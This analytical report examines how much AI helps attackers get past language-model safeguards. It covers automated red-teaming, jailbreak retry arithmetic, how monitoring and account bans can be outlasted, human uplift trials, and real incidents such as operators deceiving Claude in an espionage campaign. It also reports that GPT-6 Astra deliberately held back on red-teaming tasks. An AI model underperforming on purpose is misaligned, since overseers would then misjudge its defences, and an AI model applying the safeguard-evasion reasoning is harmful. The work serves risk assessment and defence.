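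Anthropic then excluded nine of the experts' 11 successes because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counts a break only if the guarded model carries out every step. This rule is sensible for judging one model's safeguards, since the second model may have done the dangerous part, but a real attacker can use both models. Williams and colleagues warned about this combination, and the experts used it simply to complete their tasks. A safety case that relied on the strict count would include two successes, while an attacker with the same tools would have finished 11 tasks. The developer needs both figures and an estimate of how much the guarded model contributed to the other nine.

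### Anvil's inside advantages

Anvil differs from an outside attacker in several ways. It has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, whereas a customer mostly learns only whether a request went through. It attacks with a Claude model whose own safeguards are off. The company that issues the bans also runs Anvil, so Anvil can presumably keep trying until its budget runs out.

Government testers have had some of the same help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the testers prototypes of safeguards before launch and models ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded. Anthropic found that deeper access let the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

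Comparing Anvil with an earlier Anthropic system gives a rough idea of how much access to classifier scores helps an attacker. The earlier system could back up and retry parts of a conversation, but it had no tools for probing classifier scores or exploring complex strategies. It still completed 75 of 124 cyber tasks (60%), while Anvil completed 118 on a similar budget. The scores account for only part of the 43-task difference, because some of it comes from better strategy.

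The attacking model's safeguards made a much bigger difference. When Anthropic switched them on, they blocked up to 97% of Anvil's sessions, and 85% of the blocked sessions stopped at the first request. A customer with an ordinary account who asks Claude to attack Claude therefore usually fails. These results are the closest thing to a measurement of the gap between such a customer and somebody with an unguarded copy of the same model.

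The 97% applies to one company's safeguards, though, and if that customer keeps getting blocked, they can switch to an open-weight model. They would probably succeed less often. 智东西 reports that Anvil usually breaks through more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, as the capability-gap curve would predict. The most useful number missing from the published Anvil results is probably the drop in success when an attacker uses the best open-weight model instead of an unguarded Claude, since many more people can make the open-weight attack.

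### Models that don't try their hardest

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra held back on red-teaming tasks, which is harder to detect than a refusal. A developer that uses such a model to attack its own defences may understate the danger, because a weak attack produces the same low success rate as a strong defence. A successful attack reveals a real weakness regardless of the attacker's effort, so the doubt applies to low success rates, which are the results that a safety case cites.

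Developers can partly guard against this by having human experts, or an attacker trained like GPT-Red, attack the same target. If they get through where the model failed, the developer knows that the model's failure was little evidence that the defences work, even if it can't tell whether the model lacked skill or effort. Developers still rely on their models as testers despite this risk. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes using the company's strongest models to test the barriers around its internal training and evaluation systems.

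### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic's clearest before-and-after figures concern a different kind of leak, in which users extract the hidden reasoning that Claude models write before they answer. Anthropic has classifiers to prevent this. Human experts sent about 102,200 requests over more than 27 hours before they got their first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435 requests. Anvil's worst leak was about as severe as the human experts' worst, so its advantage here was in speed and coverage.

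Anthropic used Anvil to compare successive versions of these classifiers by measuring how many requests Anvil had to send before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. For Opus 5.5 the number rose from 2,631 to 9,003, and for Fable 5.1 from 1,254 to 3,764. A library of 79 earlier sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked, cut the evaluation time from about a day to three hours.

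On a fixed set of old attacks, the share that got past the classifiers fell almost 80-fold, from 31.5% to 0.4%. For an attacker that could adapt, the defence made the job only about three times as hard. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but fixed attacks again made the defence look much stronger than adaptive ones did.

Anthropic could also check its laboratory results against customers' real attempts to extract the models' reasoning. The success rate of these attempts fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Other defences changed over the same period, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole drop to Anvil. Still, few laboratory measures of safeguards have been checked against real users at all.

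An AI agent can do some of the repair work. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safety training that somebody had stripped from a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 12B. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, then graded the results three times per question, on questions the agent had not seen in development. The stripped model gave harmful help in 470 of 663 gradings, Google's official version in 26 and the repaired model in one. But the repaired model refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 gradings, compared with eight for the official version, and this broke a limit the experimenters had set. They also didn't have anyone attack the repaired model, so the experiment shows that an agent can quickly teach a model to refuse plain requests, which is easier than teaching it to withstand attacks.

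### When the attacker can simply try again

Most published robustness figures are for a single attempt. The security startup Gray Swan tests frontier models with jailbreaks from its public red-teaming competitions and publishes the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a break rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%.

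A rate of 1.4% looks low to someone who plans to try once. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. A person might give up long before the fiftieth try, but a program will keep going, and fifty attempts use few resources.

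| Chance per attempt | Where the figure comes from | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.5% | 2% | 22% |
| 1.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 13% | 51% | over 99% |
| 2.9% | GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 25% | 77% | over 99% |
| 5.7% | Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 44% | 95% | over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. People sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, so almost everyone should have broken a model if the formula held. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Either most of the others gave up after about a dozen tries or success went mainly to skilled attackers, and probably both are true.

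So an unskilled attacker who repeats a bad idea 500 times may never succeed, while a skilled one who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the table shows. An AI attacker matters mainly because it lets unskilled people attack as skilled ones do. Gray Swan's rates can't show how large this effect is, because they come from attacks that people devised, whereas an attacker like Anvil would adapt to each model.

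Monitoring and bans are supposed to stop attackers partway through their attempts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, Claude itself assesses whether the conversation looks harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

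Even a 1% error rate prevents a company from banning people on a single flag. If errors were independent, a harmless user would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag over 50 conversations. Under a hypothetical rule that bans an account at its third flag, only about 1.4% of harmless users would lose their accounts over the same number of conversations. An attacker whose attempts each have a 78% chance of being flagged would get about four attempts per account. If 1.4% of attempts break the defences, each account would have about a 5% chance of success, and the attacker would use about 19 accounts for one break.

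An attacker who had no universal jailbreak and needed 60 separate answers would use up about 1,100 accounts. The price of resold or stolen accounts then matters far more than the price of the messages, so any estimate of an automated attacker's evasion costs should include it.

This arithmetic favours the defender in two ways. First, Zhang and colleagues measure their monitor against another classifier, so a conversation that gets past both doesn't count as a miss, and a jailbreak that gets a harmful answer out of Claude may also affect Claude's assessment of it. Second, the attacker may be able to practise unobserved, as GPT-Red did on its simulated vending machine. Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but an attacker can still rehearse against an open-weight model with similar safeguards, then use live accounts only for the attacks that worked.

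## Trials of how much AI help adds to a human attacker

Anvil and GPT-Red do most of their work without people, but the attackers in published safety cases are mostly people, such as a novice with a few weeks to spare. A developer therefore needs to know how much a good model helps such a person. Researchers try to measure this in human trials called uplift studies.

A model can help an attacker in three ways. Task help makes a person better at causing the harm, such as breaking into a server. Evasion help makes a person better at getting past a model's safeguards. In replacement, the AI does the whole job once the person starts it. In the uplift model by Clymer and colleagues, task help raises the chance of success, evasion help reduces the time an attacker loses to safeguards, and replacement can change almost every input at once. The case for assuming a matched attacker depends largely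 on evasion help, but nearly all the human trials measure task help.

### How an uplift study works

In the standard design, researchers randomly choose which participants get a model and which get only ordinary tools. Everyone works on the same task for the same time, and assessors score the results without knowing who had the model.

Random assignment keeps differences in skill and enthusiasm from being mistaken for an effect of AI. If participants could choose whether to use the model, the most experienced might choose it, and they would have done better even without it.

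The control group's tools matter just as much. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had experience with uplift studies. Some studies gave their control groups only basic internet search, while others let them consult human experts or use other software. A trial whose control group has only the internet measures the effect of having AI at all, but if that group has last year's model, the trial measures only what the newer model adds. Keeping AI away from the control group is also difficult. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

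A trial can miss a real effect if the task is so easy or so hard, given the deadline, that nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails, with or without the model. Researchers also have to pick one route to the harm, and finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on another.

Blind scoring stops assessors from favouring the group they expect to do better, but participants still know whether they have a model, which may make some of them try harder. The model can also change during the study. One team noticed that the same model refused more requests than it had when they began planning their experiment.

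The word "uplift" can mislead, since AI sometimes makes people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label partly for that reason.

### The missing trial

Researchers could directly measure how much a frontier model helps attackers by asking people to get past a model's safeguards and giving a randomly chosen group of them a frontier model to work with. There is no known public trial of this kind. One may exist in private, since researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed with Paskov and colleagues. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest public evidence and covers 30 online challenges in attacking language models. Automated approaches had a 69.5% success rate, compared with 47.6% for manual ones, though users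 chose their own methods.

A useful trial would have at least three groups: one with no AI, one with the best open-weight model, and one with a copy of the defended model without its safeguards. The difference in results between the last two groups would show how much an attacker gains from using the defended model instead of a slightly weaker one.

Such a trial might have to be large. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people got past the first question and four of them (about 1.2%) got past all eight. If AI help tripled that rate, researchers would need roughly 650 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more if they recruited ordinary novices, who would succeed less often. They could use fewer people if they recorded how many questions each person got through and how long each took. Developers could also put those times directly into a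 risk estimate as the time needed to evade safeguards. Until somebody runs this trial, developers have to use comparisons between AI systems and human red teams to infer how much AI helps people evade safeguards.

### Cyberattacks, with and without a person

UK AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half had AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Hardly anyone in either group completed the harder attacks.

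On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. If the sample split evenly between two skill levels, each group had about 39 people, and a difference would have to be around 20 points to be statistically significant. The trial was therefore too small to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one.

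AI helped novices most with the first steps of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. This matters for a risk estimate because novices who would otherwise have given up early may keep going.

The models refused requests from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measures how much models with safeguards help with the task, including the effect of time lost to refusals. It can't measure how much AI helps people evade safeguards, because the control group had no safeguards to evade.

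RAND published these results in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agent ran on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to work around processes that had hung.

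Here the AI replaces the human attacker, and the effect is far larger than that of any AI help in the trial. People with 2025 chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges in the eight hours they had. The rerun was not a trial, though, since it had no novices and no control group. Nobody was defending the target systems either. In one case, a model built on progress that a different model had made, so some runs may have been cheaper than a fresh attack.

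*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave four autonomous agents the same new challenges as the human teams in a live hacking contest. The agents beat most of the teams and would have come second overall.

A novice who can start such an agent can have it do the work, not just give advice. It may be harder to get an agent to break safeguards, because an agent on an ordinary account will often refuse, as Anvil did when Anthropic switched its safeguards on.

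### Biology on paper and at the bench

The early biology trials were small and found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies, including a 2024 trial with 15 teams that found no significant uplift and an OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students that found at most mild uplift. By 2025, Anthropic was reporting 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold from the smaller Sonnet 4.

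Those trials didn't test whether people could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a real laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 had the internet and frontier models, and 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring how much an unguarded model helps with these tasks.

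Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With rates as low as these, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

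The individual tasks showed some sign of a benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, so its significance depended on how the analysis treated dropouts. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

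Given such rare successes, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than seek statistical power, because regulators don't face a "go/no-go" decision. But a developer with a model to release does face that decision. Descriptions can show where people get stuck, but a safety case also has to quantify the risk.

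Results differ when the work is all on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to about 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). Assignment was only partly random, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI on a fixed schedule. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

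The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Although the trial tested how much models help people with tasks, this result is evidence that models could replace novices on some of those tasks. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. That suggests the safeguards of 2025 were not much of an obstacle on these questions, but the figure is self-reported and doesn't show whether a second model would have made evasion easier.

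Both trials used models from about the same period, so the hands-on work probably explains much of the difference in results. But some of the laboratory failures began with planning on the computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. In the original coding for one task, 56 people with models requested the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could work, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, not 21%, although people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

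Developers' own trials also suggest that newer models help more with tasks, though the improvement is not steady. Anthropic ran a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their written plans, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete plan. Since people made more errors with the newer Opus than with the older one, gaps of one or two errors may be mostly noise.

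### Programming

Attackers do a lot of programming, and trials of AI help with it don't require anyone to practise a crime. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran the best-known trial. It had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With tools from February to June 2025, the developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

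That result describes the tools of early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. METR (2026) began a larger follow-up experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because more and more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and its estimates of the speedup are likely too low.

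METR has since avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This pilot is a small-scale version of the comparison a developer needs between a matched attacker and one whose model is somewhat behind. In the invented pathogen example, a 1.8-fold speed-up would cut 90 days of evasion to 50. With the 30 days of ordinary work added, getting all 60 answers would take 80 days, which is still too long for an attacker who gives up on day 60. However, the 1.8-fold figure comes from one harmless task and counts only the hours people spent actively working.

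The main studies measured the following kinds of help.

| Study | People and task | Safeguards | Kind of help measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, simulated cyberattacks | On | Task help, reduced by refusals |
| Sperisen and colleagues | No human trial; an agent on the same challenges | Those of a public product | Replacement |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | Classifiers off | Task help |
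| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices, biology on a computer | On | Task help; replacement, from the models' scores alone |
| METR, developer trials | 16 and then 57 developers, their own projects | Irrelevant to harmless work | Task help |
| METR, 2026 pilot | People with either of two models, one program | Irrelevant to harmless work | Extra task help from the newer model |

### Do novices or experts gain more?

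Novices seemed to gain more in the RAND cyber trial, and a much larger experiment on ordinary work fits that pattern. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points, and the gains tended to be larger where unaided performance was lowest. But apprentices who already knew more about using AI generally gained more, and someone new to a subject may already be skilled with AI.

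Company data from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams did better with agents, and less skilled teams did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use agents, so weak teams may have turned to AI because they were struggling.

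How much AI help adds to an attacker probably depends on how easily the attacker can tell that the AI is wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid work, while experts more often slowed down to check. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but a novice in biology may not discover a mistake for weeks. Breaking safeguards falls in between, because anyone can see that a model has stopped refusing, but a novice can't easily judge whether its answer is right.

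People who delegate work to AI can also become dependent on it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except when people used it for explanations. Brosch and colleagues found no such loss among the apprentices. If attackers learn little from delegating, a ban sets them back further, at least until they find another model.

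### Volunteers are not attackers

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of participants were undergraduates. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and they could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker could do both, and could work for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

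Not all of these differences make real attackers more dangerous. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, hide from the police or join the separate tasks into one project, so the trial could overstate what a lone novice would achieve overall. It is hard to say whether AI's effect would be larger or smaller under real conditions. A determined attacker might get more out of a model by persisting with it, but volunteers who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

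Motivation may matter more in trials of evasion help than in trials of laboratory work. A volunteer who meets a refusal can go back to a search engine and risk only a lower score, whereas an attacker who needs the answer has a reason to keep trying. The attacker also risks losing an account with each attempt. A trial could imitate these incentives with the payments and ban penalties that Clymer and colleagues propose for red teams.

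### Why the results age quickly

Human trials take months to recruit for, run and publish, and models keep improving in the meantime. UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models have beaten that trend. The RAND trial used models from August 2025 and was published in May 2026. At the estimated rate, the length of task models could complete would have grown about fourfold between those dates.

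People's skill with AI can also change. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a complete novice in AI might get little from a model at first but succeed with it after six months' practice. Another complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use a newly released model a few years later. A safety case for a release needs an estimate of the later performance, because the model may still be available as its users improve.

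Developers can't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial for every model, but they can give a new model the tasks from an earlier trial to do on its own, as Sperisen and colleagues did. If it solves tasks that people using older models failed, the earlier trial no longer supports a claim that novices can't do them. If it fails, the developer learns less, because a person and a model together may succeed where neither does alone.

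## What attackers have been seen to use

Real attackers choose their own models, unlike volunteers in a trial, who use the model researchers give them. Since the summer of 2026, governments and security companies have published a good deal about attackers' choices.

### Cheap models and other people's accounts

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers run "agentic offensive frameworks" on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, first used by security testers, let an AI model plan a break-in and carry it out step by step. The resellers sell access to commercial models without the companies' permission.

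*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploit, and thinks the frameworks' tools add nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Attackers gain speed, thoroughness, quick learning from failure and low cost. An attacker who tries well-known weaknesses on thousands of systems needs a cheap model more than a highly capable one.

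ARTEX is the framework that has drawn the most attention. Its Chinese developer released it in the summer of 2026 and withdrew it in October, after criminals had begun using it, but copies still circulate. It has no built-in model, so each user connects one, and the options include Claude and GPT. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Chinese models were the most common in the copies that attackers controlled, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributes the Flash family's popularity to decent capability, a fairly low price and a lack of visible guardrails on penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission).

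These attackers could have connected a frontier model, but most didn't. Many probably weren't using the best open-weight model either, since the Flash models are a low-cost line. They still did serious damage. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours from target selection to privileged access.

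The security company CrowdStrike sees much the same among the dozens of groups it tracks. Its analyst Eric Loui said at a conference in November that attackers use older models whose safeguards "are easy to overcome", and that when a model refuses, many of them have done well enough by trying again. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the AI agent only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

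Other attackers steal access to better models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon investigation of Chinese-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. The groups covered their AI costs by using the stolen credentials to run the AI that searched for more.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports a small experiment in which fake credentials for Amazon's cloud were placed on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried to use each within ten seconds of stealing it, on the cheapest model in Amazon's AI service. The operator may have used that model only to check that the credentials worked, so the operator or a later buyer could have intended to use a stronger one.

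Attackers with resold or stolen accounts still face the provider's safeguards, but they can pay someone else to bypass them. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. An attacker who buys a jailbroken model doesn't need to know how to jailbreak one, so a safety case that measures how long a novice takes to find a jailbreak may be measuring work the novice would pay for instead.

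### A spying campaign run through Claude

Some attackers have used the best closed models directly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. According to the summary in Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, Claude mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved from one machine to the next and analysed what it found. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

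To get this help, the operators had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work. According to Anthropic, people did this without help from a second model. The group was presumably well funded, yet it chose a model that had safeguards and that its developer monitored, probably because Claude was better at the job than anything it could have run privately. That choice allowed Anthropic to notice the activity and ban the accounts. A group making the same choice now could consider much stronger open-weight models.

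The NCSC had forecast that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reported that the agency expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive models up to 2027. The incidents since then fit that forecast. Developers therefore have little reason to think that ordinary criminals have a purpose-built attacker like GPT-Red, though a state that had one would be unlikely to disclose it.

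### Breaking into computers and breaking safeguards

In all of these incidents, attackers used AI against ordinary computer systems. But a safety case that relies on safeguards needs evidence about attackers using one model to find jailbreaks in another. There is no well-documented public case of a criminal doing this.

Software built to attack computers with a model may also weaken the model's safeguards, even if nobody set out to find a jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, cites a paper on ARTEMIS, an AI system for penetration testing. The paper found that the software around the model was "directly responsible for bypassing refusal mechanisms". Retrying after a refusal is also easy to automate.

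The lack of public cases is weak evidence that attackers don't rehearse on open-weight models, because someone who rehearses privately may send the defended model only a few odd requests. A simpler explanation is that most attackers don't need to attack a defended model at all. If DeepSeek Flash is good enough for the job and doesn't refuse, an attacker gains little by fighting the safeguards on Claude or GPT. That explanation holds only while the systems attackers want to break into are weak enough for a cheap model. An attacker who wants what only a frontier model can do has a reason to attack its safeguards, and that reason gets stronger the further open-weight models trail.

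### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and measures each open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

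*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model performs against an unfamiliar target.

UK AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months gives a rough way to turn months of lag into a difference in ability. If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, the longest task they can handle, as a share of the frontier's, is

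share = 2^(−lag / 4.7)

| Measure of the lag | Lag in months | Length of task, as a share of the frontier's |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 | 61% |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 | 55% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 | 41–55% |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 | 23–31% |

These shares assume that a lag on general benchmarks carries over to hacking, which nobody has established. They would be lower if frontier models were improving faster than UK AISI estimated, as later models seem to have done, because a four-month lag would then leave an attacker further behind in capability. The gap in what the two kinds of model can do can therefore widen even if the lag in months stays the same.

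The lag also differs between kinds of cyber work. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5. It found that Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting flaws. By the autumn, an open-weight model could do some of that harder work. A report of 29 October, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, found that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows where the flaw is. According to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, UK AISI thinks open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos.

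On these figures, between three and ten months after a closed model is released, anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model of about equal ability with no safeguards. An attacker then has little reason to jailbreak the closed model, and can use the open one to look for weaknesses in the closed model's successors. This lag may give less protection against jailbreak research than against hacking, since *Claudini* found that agents running on an open-weight model have already matched Opus 4.6 at some jailbreak research.

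### How a narrow jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline

The most consequential jailbreak of 2026 did not require the attacker to use the same model that was being defended. It led the US government to order Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog collects the main statements and press reports, had a script running that recorded his access ending about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

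The government cited national security as the reason for its order. Anthropic understood the order to rest on a method of jailbreaking Fable 5, for which it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method revealed a few minor, known flaws. It called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass.

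Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report on the jailbreak when Anthropic asked for her opinion. By her account, the researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but agreed to related defensive work, and the researchers turned its output into test scripts through a manual, multi-step process. Moussouris considered this normal use of a coding model, not a bypass. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

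These accounts contain no sign that AI helped the researchers find the method. They used the defended model, with its safeguards on, and did the rest by hand, so the episode is not evidence that attackers use AI to break safeguards. It shows that a developer and a government can disagree completely about the importance of the same jailbreak. On the severity scale Anthropic drafted afterwards, the jailbreak would presumably have scored zero, since by Anthropic's account other models could do the same.

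Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again to all users worldwide. It said its classifiers keep a "safety margin", blocking some harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones, and it had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as harmless, so the classifiers are supposed to allow at least part of what the researchers asked for. Anthropic also invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne.

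If unaided people can find a jailbreak that leads a government to suspend a model, automated search could find many more like it, and someone would have to decide quickly which ones matter. According to Willison's summary, Axios reported that one way to resolve the dispute was for Anthropic to make its models impossible to jailbreak, while noting that this may not be achievable. It looks even less achievable if attackers have a tool like Anvil.

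### Why incident reports may understate the threat

Each organisation sees only part of what attackers do. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that Anthropic sees misuse of its own models only, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. It concludes that the data in Anthropic's threat reports probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. The FBI's alert has a similar bias. The researchers it cites counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that were open to the internet, which leaves out attackers careful enough to secure theirs.

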